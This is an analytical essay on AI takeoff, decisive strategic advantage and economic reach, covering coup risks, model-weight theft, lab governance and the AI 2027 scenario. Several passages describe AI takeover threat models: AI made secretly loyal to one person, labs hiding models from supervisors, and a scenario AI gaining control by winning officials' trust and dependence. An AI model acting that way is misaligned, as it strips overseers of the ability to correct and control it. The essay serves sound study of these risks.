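The leader's opportunity could also end on its own, because software progress on a fixed stock of chips eventually levels off. If the leader reaches that plateau in March and the follower reaches it in September, the leader's software advantage is enormous in April and gone by October. The leader stays ahead after that only if it has used those months to stop the rival's project or to get something the rival can't quickly copy, such as far more chips.

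How much time this takes depends on the method. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes asking practical questions about any supposed route to world domination, including what materials it needs, how others could counter it and how long someone would have to control the superintelligence. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon requires a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer. A rogue employee with a few hours of access could perhaps attempt a cyberattack but not build a fleet of drones.

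Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to a decisive lead, because a country that can destroy its enemy's cities can resist a much more advanced army. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews ways a superintelligence might overcome this deterrent, such as finding an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers or designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this would work, arguing that the other side could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon remove any advantage.

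Fearon's argument seems strong for a lead worth five or ten years, since the superpowers have searched for each other's submarines for decades without making them useless. It is much harder to be confident that the argument holds for a lead worth two hundred years. Even a false belief that a rival is close to a decisive advantage is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that such fears could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

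### Winning without a war

Forethought has studied whether one country might come to dominate the others just by growing faster. A small initial advantage can become overwhelming if AI and robots make a country's growth rate rise as its economy gets larger. This requires growth rates to differ, since economies that all grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes.

Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Country A starts at size 1, growing at 10% a year, and country B starts at 0.8, growing at 8%.

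| Years from the start | Size of A | Size of B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 9 | 10 | 2.9 | 78% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.8 | 96% |

The formula makes A's economy infinite after ten years, so it must fail before then, but A could be dominant well before it fails. The calculation also assumes that the two countries don't interact. B could copy A's technology, buy its robots, invest in its companies or charge a great deal for minerals that A needs. B might also attack while it still had a chance. If growth accelerates through trade and shared technology, as Christiano expects, B's share should fall much less than the table shows. The table is closer to the truth if A's growth depends on AI that it refuses to share.

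Someone could also use AI to seize power within their own country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. Forethought's work on coups starts from the fact that rulers have always depended on other people, including soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check. The head of a government or company could have AI systems made loyal to one person, and a developer could secretly build such loyalty into systems that other institutions then adopt. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is good at planning a coup.

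These plotters need a lead in AI over the people who would stop them, and a few weeks might be enough. They don't need a lead over foreign rivals. Success in one country wouldn't give them a decisive advantage over the world, but it would be a large step towards one if that country already had the best AI.

A fast takeoff makes coups easier in some ways, since few people outside the laboratory would know what its AI could do, and courts and legislatures would have no time to adapt. But in a slow takeoff, armies and ministries might already run largely on AI by the time AGI arrived, so whoever controlled that AI would need fewer human accomplices for a coup. Many more people would also have capable AI to help them notice a plot, though. A slow takeoff does more to prevent one company from getting far ahead of everyone else than to prevent a president from misusing an automated army.

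### Who is ahead in late 2026

The leading laboratories are American and close to one another in capability. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a 30 November essay in which Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He runs one of those companies, so he knows the field well but also has an interest in how people see the race.

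An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses a similar comparison to cast doubt on the idea of a decisive advantage, arguing that China is behind the United States "but not by years". That is reassuring only if progress stays fairly slow. At twice the old pace, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic's models, a lead of 6 to 12 months equals one to two years of progress at the old pace. At 400 times the old pace, it would equal centuries. People who agree about how far behind China is can therefore disagree about whether the gap matters, because they expect different rates of progress.

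The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. They make it harder for one company to control access to AI, because nobody can withdraw a model once it is on thousands of computers. If all American companies stopped selling AI tomorrow, the rest of the world would still have models only some months behind the best sold today.

Computing power is less evenly distributed. In an Epoch AI dataset from early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the listed AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and both countries have built many more since. But a gap of that size would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, because the number of automated researchers would depend on the number of chips. It is also one reason to think a Chinese laboratory would take longer than another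 American laboratory to catch up with an American leader that had halted.

Comparisons of released models can mislead because the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. If a company keeps each new model to itself for three months, a rival that appears to be six months behind is nine months behind, unless it also delays its releases. The gap between internal and released models also gives a company a lead over everyone outside it, including the governments that are supposed to supervise it, and outsiders know little about how large that gap is.

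### The pauses of November 2026

Anthropic has slowed down in several ways. It delayed the pretraining of its next model, which is the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

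These measures have different effects on who is ahead. Delaying a training run narrows Anthropic's lead over its competitors or, if it is behind, puts it further behind. Pausing general release, whatever the reason for the pause, widens the gap between what Anthropic has and what the public has, because the company can still use the models itself. The 14-day wait slightly limits this effect by delaying when each model starts helping to build the next.

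Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Gan's illustrative figures partly support this. A complete halt of six weeks would give an equally well-equipped rival about a third of the time it needs to close a six-month gap, but would give the follower with fewer chips only about an eighth. Anthropic's halt is only partial, though, since smaller-scale research continues.

The AI Futures Project expects much less effect on safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), its forecasters modelled the training delay and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A delay that sets one company back several weeks can give the world much less extra time to prepare, especially if the company's competitors carry on as before.

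Amodei still opposes a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would slow all American laboratories together, so none would lose ground to another, but it wouldn't slow Chinese ones. Anthropic was the first to slow down, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

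### Who controls the leaders

Very few people formally control these companies. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold that share through a company, and their control ends if the number of them still at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026). Members of the public who bought shares in November have almost no say.

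Other leading laboratories have similarly concentrated control. A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes.

This could help in an emergency, since shareholders who want higher profits can't easily overrule seven founders who want to slow down. It also means that if one of these companies ever gained a decisive advantage, a handful of people would have the formal right to decide what to do with it. In practice, the US government could step in, and it has far more power than any company today. Whether it would do so in time depends partly on whether officials knew what the company had built.

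The people with formal control might also lose it to the AI. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, told Patel in November that the risk of AI taking over within the next year was more like 10% than 1%. He thinks people would have very little chance of controlling a superintelligence whose aims differed from theirs. If they lost control, the AI would hold the decisive advantage, and it would hardly matter which company had trained it.

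### Stealing the lead

Theft can erase a lead in AI within a day. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone with the weights and enough chips can run the model immediately. A stolen training recipe is less useful at first, because the thief still needs months to train the model, but it also helps the thief build the next one.

Lifland and colleagues warned in November that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and maybe the weights. Christiano told Patel in an interview that the laboratories' security isn't strong enough. He said that if one of them built a very powerful AI and delayed deploying it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen.

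Theft of model weights would make a decisive advantage less likely, but it would also make it much harder to slow down. A laboratory with a secure six-month lead can use some of that time to check whether its AI is safe. If a rival government has the same weights, the laboratory has no such lead, and stopping would leave the rival to continue alone with a system that neither side may know how to control. Christiano therefore thinks laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets.

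A country that stole an AI model would still be at a disadvantage if it had fewer chips than the model's owner. With a fifth as many chips, it could run about a fifth as many copies, so its automated research would go more slowly. The owner could start to pull ahead again if it prevented further thefts.

Anthropic says it is using its six-week delay partly to improve the security of its weights. Weights are easier to protect than ideas because they are enormous files that a company can keep on a few guarded machines, while researchers who change jobs take many of the ideas with them.

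## How much of the economy AI reaches before one actor can dominate

How much of the economy AI reaches before one actor can dominate depends on how quickly AI gains the abilities needed to seize control, compared with how quickly people adopt AI and build things like factories. An actor who could seize control through hacking and persuasion might do so while AI generates less than 1% of the world's income. But if seizing control required millions of robots, the actor would first have to build the factories to make them, and AI would have changed most industries by then.

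### A rough calculation

The AI industry's revenue equals about 0.2% of world output. If that revenue tripled every year while the rest of the economy did not grow, it would equal 0.6% of today's output after one year, about 5% after three and nearly half after five. The table repeats this calculation for other growth rates as an illustration, not a forecast.

| Yearly growth of AI revenue | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
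|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 2-fold | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| 3-fold | 0.6% | 5.4% | 49% |
| 4.7-fold | 0.9% | 21% | 459% |

If some actor could dominate the rest a year from now, AI would be earning less than 1% of today's output in every row, so the growth rate would hardly matter. After five years it matters more than anything else. A growth rate 10% higher than expected raises the one-year figure by 10% and the five-year figure by 61%. (The 459% is only possible if the whole economy has grown enormously.)

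The date when one actor can dominate and the growth rate of AI sales are probably connected, because AI that improves quickly should sell well and also become dangerous sooner. If sales grow 4.7-fold a year and dominance comes after one year, AI sales reach 0.9% of today's output. Threefold growth with dominance after three years gives 5.4%, and twofold growth with dominance after five gives 6.4%. AI can earn half of today's output before anyone can dominate only if its sales grow very fast for years while nobody gets far enough ahead.

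Revenue is a narrow measure of AI's reach, since most firms could be using AI while its revenue was still tiny. But if reach is measured by the share of firms using AI, a firm that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot counts equally with one that has handed its accounting over to AI.

### What AI can do and what firms let it do

Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy estimates how fast AI's abilities would spread across cognitive work. It assumes that today's methods would produce AGI if developers had enough effective compute (computing power and software quality combined). Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, though anything from 10 to 100 million times as much seemed plausible.

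Developers can close that gap with bigger budgets, better chips and better software. In a simple version of the model, people working without AI's help raise effective compute about threefold a year and need eight years to close it. In a more detailed version, this takes twelve years without AI's help and five if AI takes over part of the research. Davidson also ran many simulations with different assumptions, and the median was 2.9 years. A tenth took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5.

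In the model, investment surges once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. The present data-centre boom looks like that surge, whatever the true percentage is. The model also gives some weight to AI research being easier to automate than other work. AI might be able to do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of all tasks, which would give laboratories a head start on everyone else.

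For economic reach, the most important simplification is that the model ignores delays in deploying AI. Davidson thinks AI able to do all cognitive tasks could very probably disempower humanity if it wanted to, so what matters is how much of that work firms have handed over by then. Suppose the share AI can do rises in a straight line from 20% to 100%, and firms start using each new ability after a fixed delay. On the day AI becomes able to do everything, it would actually be doing this much:

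| Time from 20% to 100% | Firms take 1 year | Firms take 2 years | Firms take 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years (10th percentile) | under 20% | under 20% | under 20% |
| 2.9 years (median) | 72% | 45% | under 20% |
| 12.5 years (90th percentile) | 94% | 87% | 68% |

The straight line and the fixed delays are made up for this example. They show that Davidson's median fits either a thoroughly automated economy or one that has barely begun to change. A one-year delay seems optimistic for most firms, given how few employees use AI every day, but five years may be too pessimistic if AI can do much of its own installation.

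### *AI 2027* as an economic scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people lose control before the best AI goes on sale to the public. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By January 2027 its unreleased model can triple the company's pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain automates coding in March. In July it announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of its best model. By September it has an AI that is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies make about a year's algorithmic progress every week.

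In October, AI is doing 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, or about one in twelve of all jobs if a third can be done remotely. Unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point in a year, partly because AI has created some new jobs. December is probably the last month in which people have any chance of keeping control. The AI that takes control reaches the public in 2028, and a large robot economy comes after that.

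Output is already "ballooning" by that December, but this provides only a few months of warning. The first people to use the strongest AI are members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, who account for a negligible part of the economy but include a large share of the people who could have stopped it.

In the scenario's second ending, OpenBrain shuts down the dangerous AI and builds one that people can supervise. The government effectively closes five rival American projects and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials then controls the best AI. AI has the same economic reach in both endings when they split in October 2027, so that reach can't decide whether people stay in charge.

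In a note added later, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI. Their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to a footnote to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. If the events in that scenario happened three years later and AI revenue tripled each year until then, AI revenue would be 27 times as large when people lost control.

### When robots and factories have to grow too

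A superintelligence in a data centre still needs others to build things for it. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that physical production will accelerate later than AI research, and more slowly. A laboratory that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to make millions of robots.

In what they call a rough note, they expect AI to start by directing human workers. Sensors could let it advise each worker in real time, which might double output per worker. Better organisation might triple firms' output, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would increase physical output about tenfold without any new robots. This estimate assumes that typical firms can be brought close to the level of the best ones and that people will tolerate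 this kind of supervision, so it is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

Robots then take over the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling of the robot population would take about a year. They think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings, as experience made robots cheaper to build.

Suppose automated industry starts at 1% of today's physical output. If it doubles every year, it takes 6.6 years to match today's total. If its growth rate also doubles after every three doublings of output, it takes 4.7 years, which still gives the world years to notice.

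In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) derives a similar growth rate from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. A fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of what it made. Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence. But the world would first have to build that economy, and in Binder's simulation of the build-out, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

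If output doubled over four years and later doubled in one, the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test. The comparison is approximate because Binder counts physical goods, not their prices. In this case, the slow growth comes after AGI because factories take time to build, and weaker AI need not have changed anything beforehand. A takeoff could therefore pass Christiano's test without giving people the early experience of weaker AI that makes a slow takeoff reassuring.

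In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production of robots of all types has doubled about every three years. A shortage of precision gears currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the scenario's million a month includes vehicles and factory equipment, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. Even so, the scenario depends on superintelligent management clearing shortages in months rather than the usual years.

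### Dominating by outproducing everyone

To dominate through production alone, a country would need AI to reach a very large part of the economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) concludes that a country or bloc of allies would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world. With less than half, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%.

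A single company would find this far harder. Forethought imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of such capital. To exceed that in nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, but the first robot doublings should take about a year. Forethought later decided that a company could more plausibly grow this fast than it had first thought, because the company might already have gone through a software intelligence explosion and designed much better machines.

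Trade would also spread the benefits. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies might earn the most by having their AI direct workers in, for example, German factories. The factory owners might keep most of the gains if several companies competed to sell that AI, but a single seller could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains itself. If robots were built in Germany, German engineers would also learn how to make more. A country might even lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrialize with it, a possibility Davidson and William MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

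The main scenarios compare as follows:

| | From AGI to superintelligence | Share of work automated | Leader's lead | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, first ending (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Four months to a year | A quarter of 2024's remote jobs, two months before people lose control | Two to three months over China | Investors and users at first, then the AIs |
| Davidson's model (Open Philanthropy) | Under a year | AI able to do 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks within 2.9 years; actual use not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled |
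| Industrial explosion (Davidson and Hadshar) | Not estimated; physical growth follows the intelligence explosion | Cognitive work first, physical work over the following years | Not estimated; two years would mean four times the production at Binder's growth rate | Owners of AI or of factories, depending on competition |

The scenarios agree more than the table suggests, because they mostly describe different stages of the same process. They disagree about whether an actor can win before the industrial stage. In *AI 2027*, an AI wins before that stage by gaining the trust of a few hundred officials, which requires no factories.

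### Rapid progress with little deployment

A laboratory might improve its AI very quickly while selling almost none of it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, about 250 people (200 employees and 50 government officials) officially know in January 2027 what OpenBrain's best model can do. The company has promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so the British government learns nothing about the model.

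A company has several reasons to behave like this. Its chips may be worth more to its own researchers than to customers, a release helps competitors copy the model, and the model may be too dangerous to sell. Secrecy may also get easier as AI takes over the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once no human knew the important secrets. That seems right about gossip and bribery, but many people would know the secrets before then, and OpenBrain has both a spy and a whistleblower during that period.

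Money limits how long a company can keep its AI secret. A company spending as fast as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026 would need about $70 billion from other sources to go a year without customers. A government could provide that, and so could investors who expected a large return soon. A few months of secrecy seems plausible, but several years would probably require state backing or a way to train AI that didn't depend on experience with customers.

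Economic statistics would be misleading throughout, because they would measure the reach of the older models that rivals were still selling. AI revenue might keep tripling. If dominance came after three years, AI could account for 5% of output even though no one outside one building had used the system that made its owner dominant.

### Gradual progress with rapid adoption

In the opposite case, which gets less attention, AI might improve steadily while firms put each improvement to work almost immediately. A RAND study of AI and growth between 2025 and 2045 includes a broadly similar scenario, "Tool World", in which specialised systems make people more productive but never become generally intelligent.

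If AI revenue doubled every year for eight years, it would reach about half of today's economic output. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, it would reach about 12% of today's output after ten years. Growth like that requires a long run of useful products and enough time before AGI, but not a breakthrough. Binder says nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, and the later date would give even cautious firms time to adopt weaker AI.

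A breakthrough is unlikely to give one actor dominance here. A laboratory three months ahead would have a slightly better product, and its rivals, their customers and their armies would all have good AI of their own. But one supplier could still come to run most hospitals, banks and ministries without having the best AI, and it would have power over them because it would be hard to replace.

Current evidence doesn't favour this case. Models are improving faster than before, and most firms use them for a small part of their work. The case would look much more likely if the models' weakness in judgement proved hard to fix, since AI would then remain a tool that needs people, and firms would have years to learn how to use it.

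### What economic weight does to control

Wide use makes an AI company easier to watch, but also harder to stop. Millions of customers find out what a model can do, including things its maker missed or didn't mention. Workers notice which tasks it takes over. Investors demand accounts, and officials who use a system are less likely to dismiss it as science fiction. In *AI 2027*, the public first hears of OpenBrain's most dangerous model from a leaked memo, because nobody outside the company has been able to try it.

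But switching AI off would do more economic damage as its share of the economy grew. At 0.6% of output, a government could close every AI company and cause less damage than an ordinary recession. At 5%, the loss would be comparable to a severe recession, and at half, it would be ruinous. These comparisons are crude, since some customers could go back to older methods and others would lose much more than they pay for AI. Still, they suggest that governments will know little about AI while they can intervene without much damage, and that by the time they know a great deal, the damage would be too great.

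Competition weakens this dilemma. Suppose an AI system saves a hospital group $50 million a year and a rival's system would save it $45 million. The leader can charge at most $5 million more than the rival before the group switches. Without a rival, it could charge nearly the whole $50 million or demand something other than money. Customers have leverage when they can switch quickly and the company needs their payments. A government with several similar suppliers can also ban one without shutting down its own offices.

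Revenue can strengthen the leader or its rivals, depending on how customers divide their spending. If AI earned $5.4 trillion a year, as in the threefold case after three years, and every company spent 40% of its revenue on chips and research, a leader with 80% of the market could spend $1.7 trillion and its rivals $0.4 trillion combined. If five companies split the market equally, each could spend $0.4 trillion. Economists would expect high profits to attract competitors, but that happens only if those competitors can get chips and learn the methods before the leader has used its income to buy most of the chip supply.

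Forethought describes how a company could deliberately make the government rely on its services, then warn that antitrust action would have severe economic consequences. The AI in *AI 2027* gains a similar hold without threatening anyone. Officials talk to it for hours a day, and losing it would feel like losing both a laptop and a best friend. A state could still threaten a private monopoly through its control of the company's electricity and buildings, but that threat would be much weaker against an AI that had become the state's main adviser.

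Leverage also takes time to use. In AI 2027, after a leak in October 2027, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause and the government puts its own people on a committee overseeing OpenBrain. In the scenario's first ending, that committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on, and about two months later it's too late to stop. If takeoff lasted years, there would be more time for customers to change suppliers, legislators to pass laws and voters to elect somebody else. If dominance is possible within one year, the decisions of a few executives and officials probably matter more than anything the wider economy can do.

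Workers' bargaining power may rise before it falls. While AI directs human labour, production still depends on people for physical work, and Binder expects that more people might work in factories during the first boom. Countries with skilled workers and good machine tools would have leverage because they could withhold them. A few jobs that resist automation would not preserve this power for long. If people were still needed for one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

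Once machines can do all the work and make more machines, even a large economy no longer gives ordinary people leverage over whoever runs it. Binder compares such a country to a petrostate, whose rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they don't need them as taxpayers or soldiers. People who want a share in the output of automated industry, or a veto over how its owners use it, would do better to secure it in law while their work still has economic value.
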